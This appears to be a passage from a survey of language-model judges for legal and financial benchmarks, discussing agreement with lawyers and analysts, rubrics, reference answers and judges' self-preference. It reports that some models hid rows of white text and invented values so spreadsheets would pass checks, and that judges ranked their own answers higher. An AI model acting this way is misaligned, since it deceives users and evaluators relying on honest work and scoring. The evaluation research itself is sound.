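Recall here is the share of the needed points that the answer contains, not the share of faults that a judge catches. F1 is the overall relevance score. Incorrect points lower the correctness score but do not affect F1.

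One example question is about the payment terms of a services agreement. The answer contains three points: the terms depend on a schedule in another document, invoices are due within 45 days, and an order form may set different terms. The judge labelled the first two correct and the third irrelevant. It also added a point missing from the answer, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Correctness is therefore 2/2 = 1, while precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

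The judge's "irrelevant" label is debatable, because a customer who asks when to pay may need to know that the order form can override the 45 days. If the judge had labelled that point correct, F1 would have risen from 0.67 to 0.86. The formulas also give every point equal weight, so a wrong deadline for bringing a claim lowers the score no more than a wrong postal address does, although Enguehard and colleagues note that users can adjust the scores to their priorities.

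One study tested a language-model judge that splits each answer into parts, comparing its scores with lawyers' ratings on a private set of contracts and on contracts from LegalBench, a public benchmark. For relevance, the correlation with the lawyers was 0.370 on the private set and 0.354 on LegalBench. For correctness, it was 0.259 on the private set and 0.700 on LegalBench. Ready-made judging tools that used the same model but scored answers differently had correlations between −0.13 and 0.08, so splitting the answer seems to help.

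The correlation of 0.700 needs some caution because it is partly based on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Models had made so few errors on the LegalBench questions that the researchers added 20 answers they had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong, bringing the total to 170. On the private contracts, LeMAJ's correctness score matched the lawyers' rating, to the nearest quarter point, for 95% of answers. But typically more than 90% of the answers in this work were fully correct, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would have done almost as well.

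Two legal experts also scored 150 of the LegalBench answers, both as a whole and point by point. Working through the same list of points raised their agreement on correctness from 77% to 88% of answers, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The judge's low correlation on relevance may therefore be due as much to the lawyers' disagreement as to its own mistakes.

### Using a court's judgment as the rubric

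*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses court judgments to determine which points matter. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from South Korean district courts. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, and the researchers inspected and corrected the 300 trees they used for testing.

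In one case, a dead man's family sued an insurer. The top of the tree is the claim that the insurer must pay. That claim depends on whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. To decide whether it was external, the court had to consider whether the man had choked or had fainted from an existing illness. Each issue in the tree includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

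The candidate sees the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. For each issue, the judge decides whether the candidate raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. The score, out of ten, is:

LEGIT score = 5F + 2K/N + 3J/N

F is 1 if the predicted order matches the court's and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of issues below the top of the tree, K is the number the candidate raised, and J is the number it both raised and decided as the court did. Suppose there are four issues, and a candidate raises three and decides two of those as the court did. It earns 1.5 points for coverage and 1.5 for correctness, for a total of 8 if the order is right and 3 if it is wrong.

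Two independent groups of licensed lawyers scored answers to 44 of the problems, and the agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and OpenAI's and Google's closed models was 0.62 to 0.74. For Gemma 3, an open Google model, it was 0.53 with the 12-billion-parameter version and only 0.20 with the 4-billion-parameter version, even with a detailed rubric.

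Lee and colleagues found that the judge tended to be more lenient than the lawyers. It gave credit to answers that discussed the wrong legal concept if that concept resembled the right one. Such errors can be serious. In English contract law, for example, a void contract never had any effect, while a voidable one is valid unless a party sets it aside.

The lawyers' agreement was high partly because the researchers excluded cases whose outcome lay in the court's discretion, such as the length of a prison sentence within a permitted range. They also treated the court's conclusion as correct, so the lawyers never had to decide whether a different conclusion was defensible. Half of the score depends on the final order, which is probably easier to check than the reasoning, and this may also raise agreement. LEGIT is therefore good evidence that strong language-model judges can approach lawyers'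 level of agreement on questions a court has settled, but it does not test them on open questions.

### Whether a judge could replace a grader

BenGER tests judges on exam answers, where graders can more easily disagree. Nagl and colleagues collected 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution written by a person without AI, one by a person working with AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The case's creator also graded each solution. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same 100-point rubric as the human graders.

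On the 30 solutions written by people, with or without AI help, the judge's mean score was within 0.01 points of the blind reviewers' mean. The judge was neither strict nor lenient overall, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. On a typical solution, its score differed from the reviewers' mean by 10.8 points. Errors of this size can easily change who passes, because the pass mark is 50 and the judge's scores for solutions written without AI also averaged 50. The judge and the reviewers agreed on which solutions passed or failed with a kappa of 0.60.

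The reviewers also differed widely. Across all 45 solutions, the gap between the highest and lowest of their three scores averaged 23.9 points. This gap is the distance between two extremes, while the judge's 10.8 is a distance from a mean, so the two can't be compared directly. But if the reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 23.9 implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a fourth reviewer would miss the mean of the other three by about 13 points. By this rough estimate, the judge was slightly closer to the reviewers than another reviewer would have been on human-written solutions (10.8 points), and about as close on model-written ones (13.1 points).

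Nagl and colleagues also ran a formal replacement test against two references. The judge passes if it matches the reference grades about as well as at least half of the reviewers it would replace, with an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person.

| Solutions | Reference grades | Allowance | Share of reviewers matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 human-written | Other blind reviewers | 0.15 | 0.60 | Pass |
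| 15 model-written | Other blind reviewers | 0.15 | 0.00 | Fail |
| 30 human-written | Creator of the case | 0.20 | 0.60 | Pass |
| 15 model-written | Creator of the case | 0.20 | 0.00 | Fail |

The judge failed against both references on model-written solutions, which are the texts that a benchmark of language models mainly needs it to score.

The samples are too small to settle the question. The judge passed by matching three of the five reviewers. In these tests, each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions, but the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. When Nagl and colleagues dropped two human-written solutions that another judge had failed to score, the main judge's result rose from 0.60 to 0.80. The main judge's 95% confidence interval extended below the pass mark, as did those of the five other judges they tried.

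Small samples also make the test harder to pass, because the judge needs statistically significant evidence against each reviewer. That could partly explain why the judge failed on model-written solutions, where each reviewer had graded only about nine. But its results were worse there even before significance was tested. The average chance that the judge came at least as close to the other blind reviewers as the reviewer it would replace was 62% on human-written solutions and 41% on model-written ones.

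The choice of judge also matters. Of the five other judges, only Claude Opus 4.7 passed when grading human-written solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers' mean and model-written ones 18.2 points above it. A law school that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare students with language models would give the models an advantage of about 11 points.

### When judges agree with one another

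Language-model judges may agree with one another on a score without agreeing with lawyers. Raina and colleagues asked three senior law students, supervised by an expert, to rate GPT-5.4's reasoning in the human rights cases. In its four-step test, the Court considers whether the state interfered with free expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The students compared GPT-5.4's reasoning at each step with the Court's and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. Three language-model judges did the same.

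The judges agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, with correlations of 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

The students' low alpha makes this conclusion less certain. Raina and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of the ratings, since most were 4 or 5 and 87% were within one point of each other. Ratings that vary so little are a poor standard for testing a judge. If 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student's ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of the three students' average as 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23. Even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every answer would then correlate with that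 average at only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48. The real ceiling may be higher, because alpha also falls when raters use different parts of the scale. Still, a correlation of 0.33 looks less weak against a ceiling near 0.48 than against 1. The study doesn't establish whether the judges are valid, because its human ratings are too noisy.

The students found the most serious weaknesses in the last step, where the Court weighs free expression against competing interests, but for two of the three prompts the judges gave their lowest scores to the step before it. In one case, about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large amounts of such material for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analysis omitted this practical point. If judges overlook the same omission, they will agree with one another about an answer that lacks something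 important.

The language-model judges in *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) agree with one another even more closely. The benchmark has 74 questions from the exams that Brazilian lawyers take to become magistrates, including exercises in drafting complete judgments. Four judges scored 23 models against the official rubrics. Their rankings of the models had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

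Such close agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge. When Pires and colleagues left out each judge in turn, no model moved more than two places. But the ranking was fairly easy to agree on, because averaging each judge's scores over all 74 questions hides disagreements about single answers, and the models' overall scores ranged widely, from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10.

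W also doesn't measure how strict each judge is. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-4.1 an average of 5.73 and GPT-5.1 gave it 4.68, so whether GPT-4.1 passed a cutoff of 5 would depend on the judge. In BenGER, the rankings from the other five judges correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with the main judge's, but the six judges' pass rates for the same set of model-written solutions ranged from 58% to 88%.

Agreement among the judges also cannot rule out a shared error, such as rewarding long, formal answers, as Pires and colleagues acknowledge. As a check, they gave GPT-5.2 the rubrics before it answered, and the judges scored its answers 9.96 on average. The judges can therefore recognise an answer that contains what the rubric requires. They might still fail to notice when an answer names the right doctrines but misapplies one of them. Testing this would require lawyers to score a sample of the same answers.

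### Where lawyers checked the verdicts

Lawyers and a language-model judge rated different models highest in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025). The questions came from a Facebook group where Bangladeshi lawyers advise the public, and four models answered them in Bengali. Lawyers and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers to 50 complex questions from 1 to 5.

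The lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.25 against 3.96), while the judge rated Gemini higher (3.77 against 3.61). On a Wilcoxon test, which compares the two models question by question, the difference was statistically significant for the lawyers (p = 0.001) but not for the judge (p = 0.355). The lawyers' scores for the two models differed most on clarity, followed by completeness. The judge gave both models the same score for completeness and scored Gemini slightly higher for clarity.

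This result depends on the choice of test. Tukey's test, which compares the models' averages and corrects for the number of comparisons, found no significant difference in either set of scores (p = 0.15 for the lawyers and 0.79 for the judge). The Wilcoxon test has the advantage of comparing answers to the same question, but with only 50 questions, the lawyers' preference for GPT-4.1 Mini is tentative. Both the lawyers and the judge placed the same two models above the other two, so the judge would have been useful for narrowing the choice to those two, but not for choosing between them. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the model it ranked first, which may have influenced its ranking.

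Judges do much better when the question is narrow. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for missing facts before predicting the outcome of a Chinese civil case. Two legal experts checked 300 decisions by the judge, DeepSeek-R1, 100 for each of three tasks.

| Judge's task | Judge and experts' agreed labels | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a consultation as complete or incomplete | 93% (κ = 0.86) | 96% (κ = 0.92) |
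| Check whether a question targets the missing fact | 89% (κ = 0.78) | 92% (κ = 0.84) |
| Identify the outcome a model predicted | 96% (κ = 0.92) | 98% (κ = 0.96) |

The judge came within three percentage points of the experts on every task. As in some of the medical studies, the comparison favours the judge a little, because Zhang and colleagues measured it against the experts' combined verdict. Even so, the agreement is high enough to support using the judge for these tasks, though none of them required it to assess the quality of a legal argument. In the last task, for instance, it only had to identify whether a model had predicted that the court would support, partly support or dismiss a claim.

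### Ranking answers by lawyers' preferences

The studies above compare a judge's verdicts with a grade, a label or a court's conclusion. LegalBench2 instead ranks answers by attorneys' preferences, so an answer can do well without matching a reference. This suits legal advice, where two competent attorneys may recommend different courses of action, but it means a judge counts as right when it prefers the answers that attorneys prefer.

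Suppose ten attorneys compare two letters to a client with a weak claim. Six prefer the letter that recommends settling, and four prefer the letter that recommends suing. A language-model judge that chooses the first letter agrees with 60% of the attorneys, the highest agreement possible on this pair. If a benchmark reported only that the judge was 60% accurate, readers would mistake the attorneys' disagreement for errors by the judge.

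Preferences may not fit on a single scale. Suppose one attorney ranks three letters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majority preferences, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Averaging scores from more judges therefore wouldn't help.

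Some legal questions still have one correct answer, such as whether a cited case exists or when the time limit for a claim expires. Attorneys who compare two letters quickly may prefer the better written one and overlook an invented case. A judge can check such facts against a source and fail any letter that gets them wrong, regardless of how many attorneys liked it. For the choice between settling and suing, reporting how the attorneys split would be more accurate than giving either letter a single score.

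## What reference answers and rubrics add in financial evaluation

Many financial questions have an answer that an expert can write down in advance, such as the expense a company should record for a lease. This makes finance a good field for testing how much a judge depends on its own knowledge when it isn't given the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that, without a correct reference answer, the judges in its experiment agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

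### Judging with and without the answer

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked answers for the experiment, arranged as 80 two-part conversations. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older public benchmark, and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models. Each of the 1,200 answers received three annotations of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict, so the results cover answers that were easier to judge.

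Five of the six models then served as judges. In one task, the judge decided whether a single answer was correct. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed when they reversed the order of the answers. The judge worked either without a reference answer or with one, which was its own answer or the expert's. Because the annotators had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not.

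The table gives the pairwise kappa between three of the judges and the annotators.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
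| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had not. With the expert's answer as the reference, its kappa on the missed questions was 0.83, so difficulty can't explain most of the drop, although those questions are probably harder for any judge.

Developers sometimes ask a judge to solve a problem before grading someone else's solution. In the pairwise task, this helped all five judges on questions they had answered correctly and none of them on questions they had answered incorrectly, so the technique seems to reinforce the judge's own answer, whether or not it is right. Developers can't tell which group a new question belongs to without checking the judge's answer, and they use a judge to avoid that work.

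The annotators also saw the expert answers and had instructions to treat them as correct when grading. The high agreement in the last column therefore shows that a judge can apply an answer key much as an analyst does.

### How a fluent wrong answer passes

One of the questions is about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Under the standard, a company normally records a leased item as an asset and the payments it owes as a liability. If the lease lasts 12 months or less, or the item is of low value, such as a telephone, the company can instead spread the payments evenly over the lease as an expense.

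In the question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The model must show the effect on her accounts for the year ended 31 December 2023. The expert's answer is:

Annual expense = (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 = $10,500

Expense for nine months of 2023 = 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

Accrued expense (owed but not yet paid) = 7,875 − 3,000 = $4,875

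In an invented wrong answer, a two-year lease is too long for the short-term exemption, so Abigail must record an asset and a liability. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the answer values the two later payments at $16,735 and the asset at $19,735. It adds $7,401 of depreciation to about $628 of interest, for a total expense of about $8,029. The arithmetic is right and the method is the usual one for leases, but the first step is wrong because the exemption for low-value items has no time limit.

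A judge without a reference can check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, even when the answer omits the low-value exemption. If the judge also misses the exemption, asking it to write its own reference makes things worse. That reference will contain the same asset and liability as the wrong answer, so the judge will pass the wrong answer and fail the expert's.

Comparing the wrong answer with the expert's reveals the error, but more clearly in some figures than in others. The two expenses differ by only about 2%, which a careless judge might attribute to rounding. The liabilities differ much more, at roughly $17,360 in the wrong answer and $4,875 in the expert's.

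A reference can also make a judge too strict. IFRS 16 permits the simpler treatment but doesn't require it. An answer that explained this choice and used the ordinary treatment would be defensible, but a judge that compared only the figures would fail it. To prevent this, the question could state which treatment Abigail has chosen, or the reference could include both.

### Checking the references

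Some reference answers in existing benchmarks are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle as zero when it is three.

Expert answers also contain small errors. In a question about the loan-to-value ratio of a security, the published answer divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gives 33.24%. The correct result is 33.26%. The error is harmless here because both round to 33%, but a judge that required a match to two decimal places would mark a correct answer wrong.

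To measure how much wrong references harm judging, the researchers edited the expert answers to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 with the altered references, because judges marked correct answers wrong when they contradicted the reference. References taken from unrelated questions did much less harm, with a kappa of 0.50.

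GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference, even though the prompt stated that the reference was always correct. In one case, the altered reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the error and passed the correct answer. Overruling references is useful if they are unreliable, but a judge that does so may also reject a correct reference that it misinterprets.

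Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a model can write the reference answers if people check them. When the references were GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, kappa was 0.61, fairly close to the 0.69 for expert-written references. This saves work on questions a model can answer, but an expert still has to write the reference when every available model gets the question wrong.

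A good reference can matter more than a good judge. When marking single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when given expert references. GPT-4o reached 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. Even the weakest judge with expert references did better than programs that measured how closely an answer's wording or meaning resembled the expert's.

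Reference answers are worth the effort for a benchmark, because the builder can use each one to grade every model. They are less useful to a bank that checks live replies to customers, because customers keep asking new questions that often have no reference answer yet.

### What newer judges may change

All five judges date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. Current models would probably get many more right, so as judges they would less often lack the knowledge they need. Some judges, like the one in *FrontierFinance*, can also look facts up.

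The problem is likely to persist on the hardest questions, which are the ones benchmark builders look for. For *ProfBench*, for example, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked professionals for tasks that would be difficult even for the leading models of July 2025. A task that is too hard for the best models being tested may also be too hard for a judge of similar ability. Stronger models also make subtler mistakes, so a judge that could catch a 2024 model's errors may miss those of its successor.

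### Rubrics for long financial work

An expert can write one correct figure for the telephone lease, but there is no single correct spreadsheet for the purchase of a company. Two analysts may organise the calculations differently and forecast different sales, and both may produce sound spreadsheets. A financial rubric breaks the work into parts that a judge can check, as do the issue trees that Lee and colleagues made from court judgments.

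The rubrics in *FrontierFinance* have 5 to 11 categories and up to 140 criteria. The rubric for a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, starts with a condition that can reduce the whole score to zero. The spreadsheet fails this condition if it uses the wrong company filing or mixes financial periods. Graded criteria follow. On one of them, the spreadsheet gets 50 points if all the data come from permitted sources with clear labels, but 20 if one label is imprecise. Mistakes that take longer to repair lead to larger deductions.

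Human graders scored ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, spending more than two and a half hours on each. The correlation between the judge's scores and theirs rose from 0.20 without the rubric to 0.62 with it. Some of this gain may come from other differences between the two set-ups. The judge without the rubric gave one overall score, following a short guide written by someone without financial expertise, while the judge with the rubric worked through the categories in turn. The human graders also used the rubric, so part of the gain comes from giving the judge the same standard as the people it was compared with.

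Even with the rubric, the judge consistently scored the models' work higher than the human graders did. Correlation doesn't detect this, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0 on all 25 tasks, and the human graders gave it 61.8 on the ten they graded. The sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly.

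For a bank, the human graders' view of whether each spreadsheet was worth repairing may be more informative than either average. They considered six of Opus 4.6's ten spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the human experts'. One model used about 88 hidden rows of white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. In other cases, models invented values to make a balance sheet balance. A judge that checks only whether the totals match would give credit for this. That may be one reason for the high scores, although *FrontierFinance* doesn't test that explanation.

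### Agreement on single criteria

A score for a whole spreadsheet combines many decisions. Other benchmarks test the judge on one decision at a time, by having it determine whether an answer meets a single criterion.

*PRBench* has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones. Its experts gave each rubric criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion must cover one point and contain everything a grader needs to judge whether a response meets it. A different expert then reviewed the rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

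Even with a rubric, experts often disagreed about whether an answer met its criteria. On 101 tasks, the kappa between two experts was 0.589. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.605 and 0.603), while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed somewhat less (0.535). The experts scored slightly higher than all three judges on macro F1. These figures combine law and finance, so they don't show how well the judges did in finance alone.

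ProfBench covers finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. One finance task asks for an investment memo on a body that sells bonds to pay for vaccines. A criterion for it is whether the memo says that a breach of the body's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The judge sees the memo and the criterion, but not the original task. If yᵢ is 1 when the memo meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's importance from 1 to 4, the memo's score is:

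Score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Missing one critical criterion therefore costs as much as missing four of the least important ones.

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used newer judges and removed experts from most of the process. Its 104 questions came from users of a Chinese financial research service, and ten commercial products produced reports on each. Language models then wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria based on those reports. To test the judges, three analysts with about ten years' experience each and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided whether reports met a sample of the criteria.

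| Benchmark | Sample | Judges and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (law and finance) | 101 tasks | κ = 0.535 to 0.605 | κ = 0.589 |
| ProfBench (four fields) | 1,127 decisions for the experts' agreement | Macro F1 = 0.792 for the best judge | κ = 0.912 |
| FinResearchBench II (finance) | 4,052 decisions | κ = 0.694 | κ = 0.622 |

In FinResearchBench II, the judges agreed with the analysts more than the analysts agreed with each other. The comparison seems fair because it compares individual judges with individual analysts. When the three judges were unanimous and the three analysts were too, the two groups gave the same verdict in 98.67% of cases. When the judges were split, the analysts were also split 60% of the time, so disagreement among the judges is a useful reason to have a person review the case.

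ProfBench gives reason not to treat a kappa of about 0.6 as the upper limit of agreement among experts. Its annotators agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because the criteria require specific statements and reviewers had sent 41.4% of the criteria back for improvement. Disagreement among experts therefore can't easily explain the judges' errors. Finance was one of the judges' weaker fields. The best judge overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro F1 of 0.719 in finance, compared with 0.873 in physics and 0.826 in consulting.

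Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high improved its macro F1 in physics from 0.868 to 0.902 but lowered it in finance from 0.712 to 0.694. If unclear criteria or mistaken human labels explain the finance result, a more capable judge may not help either. The agreement figure of 0.912 covers all four fields together, so the finance labels could be less reliable than the labels overall.

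Wang and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured particular models. Compared with human labels, GPT-4.1 as judge passed too many criteria for all three candidate models, by 5.5, 4.6 and 5.0 percentage points. Since the three errors are nearly equal, they barely affect the ranking.

### Where the criteria come from

After testing the judges, Luan and colleagues used them to choose which criteria to keep. They kept a criterion only if the three judges agreed on all ten reports for a question, and if at least one report met it and at least one did not. Of the 14,450 criteria, 3,687 passed the first filter and 2,600 passed both. They call these 2,600 "gold", but state that this means reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

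Requiring unanimity when filtering criteria removes vague ones, but it can also remove important ones that take judgment. When a judge was run repeatedly in a separate test, its verdict changed on 10.0% of criteria about a report's insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. A rubric built this way may therefore favour what is easy to check.

Criteria written from the reports can also miss something that every report leaves out. Suppose all ten reports on a company overlook a loan that falls due next month. The models that write the criteria may omit it too, and the best report could get full marks without mentioning it. An analyst who writes the rubric from the company's accounts is more likely to include the loan. As with the physicians' rubrics in Buckley and colleagues' study, high agreement between judges and experts wouldn't reveal the omission.

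### Answers that go out of date

A correct reference answer can go out of date. One question in the data published with *No Free Labels* asks about a person's US income tax for "the most recent tax year". The standard deduction, which taxpayers can subtract from their income, usually changes every year. A judge with last year's reference will fail an answer that uses the new amount and pass one that uses the old amount.

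Market questions go out of date faster. In *BizFinBench*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the example "Why did Tesla stock soar?", which could refer to many different days. They attach the date the user asked the question and collect prices and news from around that time. Without the date, a judge could not tell a correct explanation from one that fits an earlier rise.

Another option is to give the judge dated evidence instead of a reference answer. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about companies in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large firms. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives company filings and market data from before a cutoff date and scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The cutoff keeps later events out of the evidence, though the judge's training data may still include some of them.

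Dated evidence, such as share prices, can help a judge catch answers that accept a false assumption in the question. When asked whether Nvidia's "pullback" in July 2025 was a buying opportunity, three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying, although the share price had not pulled back that month. A judge that relies on memory instead of the price data might make the same mistake.

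The judge has to see the same evidence for every candidate model. If it sees whatever documents each model retrieved, it will see more support for the claims of models that retrieved more. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by using one set of evidence per question. They checked the judge against a human expert on only 48 answers, but none of its scores differed from the expert's by more than two points. Its relevance scores were slightly too high.

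### Forecasts and advice

Some of the questions in FinResearchBench II have no correct answer when the user asks them. One user asked whether a particular share would rise or fall the next day, and another asked when the price of gold would correct. The criteria cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so a report could meet all of them and still predict the wrong direction.

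Once the outcome is known, scoring a stock-price prediction doesn't require a language-model judge. BizFinBench scores its 497 stock-price predictions by accuracy. But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. When a good forecaster gives shares a 70% chance of rising, they should still fall about three times in ten, so a fair test needs many forecasts. Before the outcome is known, a judge can only check whether the forecast uses correct figures, considers contrary evidence and expresses a reasonable amount of doubt.

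Advice is also difficult to grade because the best answer depends on the person asking. One user asked which of two medical companies was the more suitable investment. A retired person who needs the money next year and a 30-year-old saving for retirement could reasonably get different answers. If the reference answer names one company, every response is judged against one adviser's opinion about one kind of investor.

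With a rubric, a judge can check whether the answer asks how long the user plans to invest, describes the main risks and gets the companies' figures right. But experts can't list every acceptable argument. Agrawal and colleagues had experts name the financial indicators sufficient to answer each question, but they don't require an answer to use them all, because other evidence may support a sound conclusion. A judge that treated the list as compulsory would mark down an adviser who reached a good recommendation using other evidence.

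## Experiments on whether judges favour their own model's answers

In the Bengali legal study, a Gemini judge ranked a Gemini model first, although lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 Mini. This may reflect self-preference, but ranking its own model first doesn't by itself show that a judge is biased, because an accurate judge would also choose that model's answers most of the time if they were the best.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solve part of this problem by changing only the judge. If a model ranks its own answer first and seven other models rank it fifth, the difference must come from the judges.

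### Three measures of self-preference

In this design, J models answer the same question, and each then scores and ranks all J answers, with 1 as the best rank. For any one answer, let r be the rank from the model that wrote it and R the average rank from the other judges. Let s and S be the corresponding scores. For one question, the measures are:

Answer Rank Bias = R − r

Answer Score Bias = s − S

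Own-Answer Win Rate = (J − r) / (J − 1)

The first two are positive when a judge treats its own answer more favourably than the other judges do. The third is the share of competing answers that the judge places below its own. In this invented example, three models judge one another's answers on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Judge | Answer by A | Answer by B | Answer by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (1st) | 2.5 (2nd) | 2.0 (3rd) |
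| B | 4.0 (2nd) | 4.5 (1st) | 3.5 (3rd) |
| C | 4.0 (2nd) | 4.5 (1st) | 3.0 (3rd) |

The other two judges both rank A's answer second, so A's rank bias is 2 − 1 = +1. Its score bias is 3.0 − 4.0 = −1. Judge A scores its own answer one point lower than the others do but still ranks it first, because it scores the competing answers even lower. B has the same 100% win rate as A, but judge C also ranks B's answer first, so B's rank bias is only 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. C ranks its own answer last, as the others do, so its rank bias is zero.

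Comparing how different judges rate the same answer doesn't show which judge is right. Suppose one model's answer warns of a rare drug interaction, and the other models lack that information. The first model will correctly rank its answer higher than the others do.

### Eight models and 620 clinicians' questions

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The same eight models then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers by overall clinical judgment.

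In the table, the first two columns of figures follow from the published win rates and rank biases.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answer | Average rank from other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
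| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The two Qwen models lost most of their own comparisons, so a win rate alone would have made them look unbiased.

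Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, and the other judges ranked them second on average. It could therefore raise them by only about one position, so its rank bias of +0.97 was close to the maximum possible. GPT-5.6 Sol could raise its own answers by 3.7 positions, so Claude's lower rank bias doesn't show that it favours itself less.

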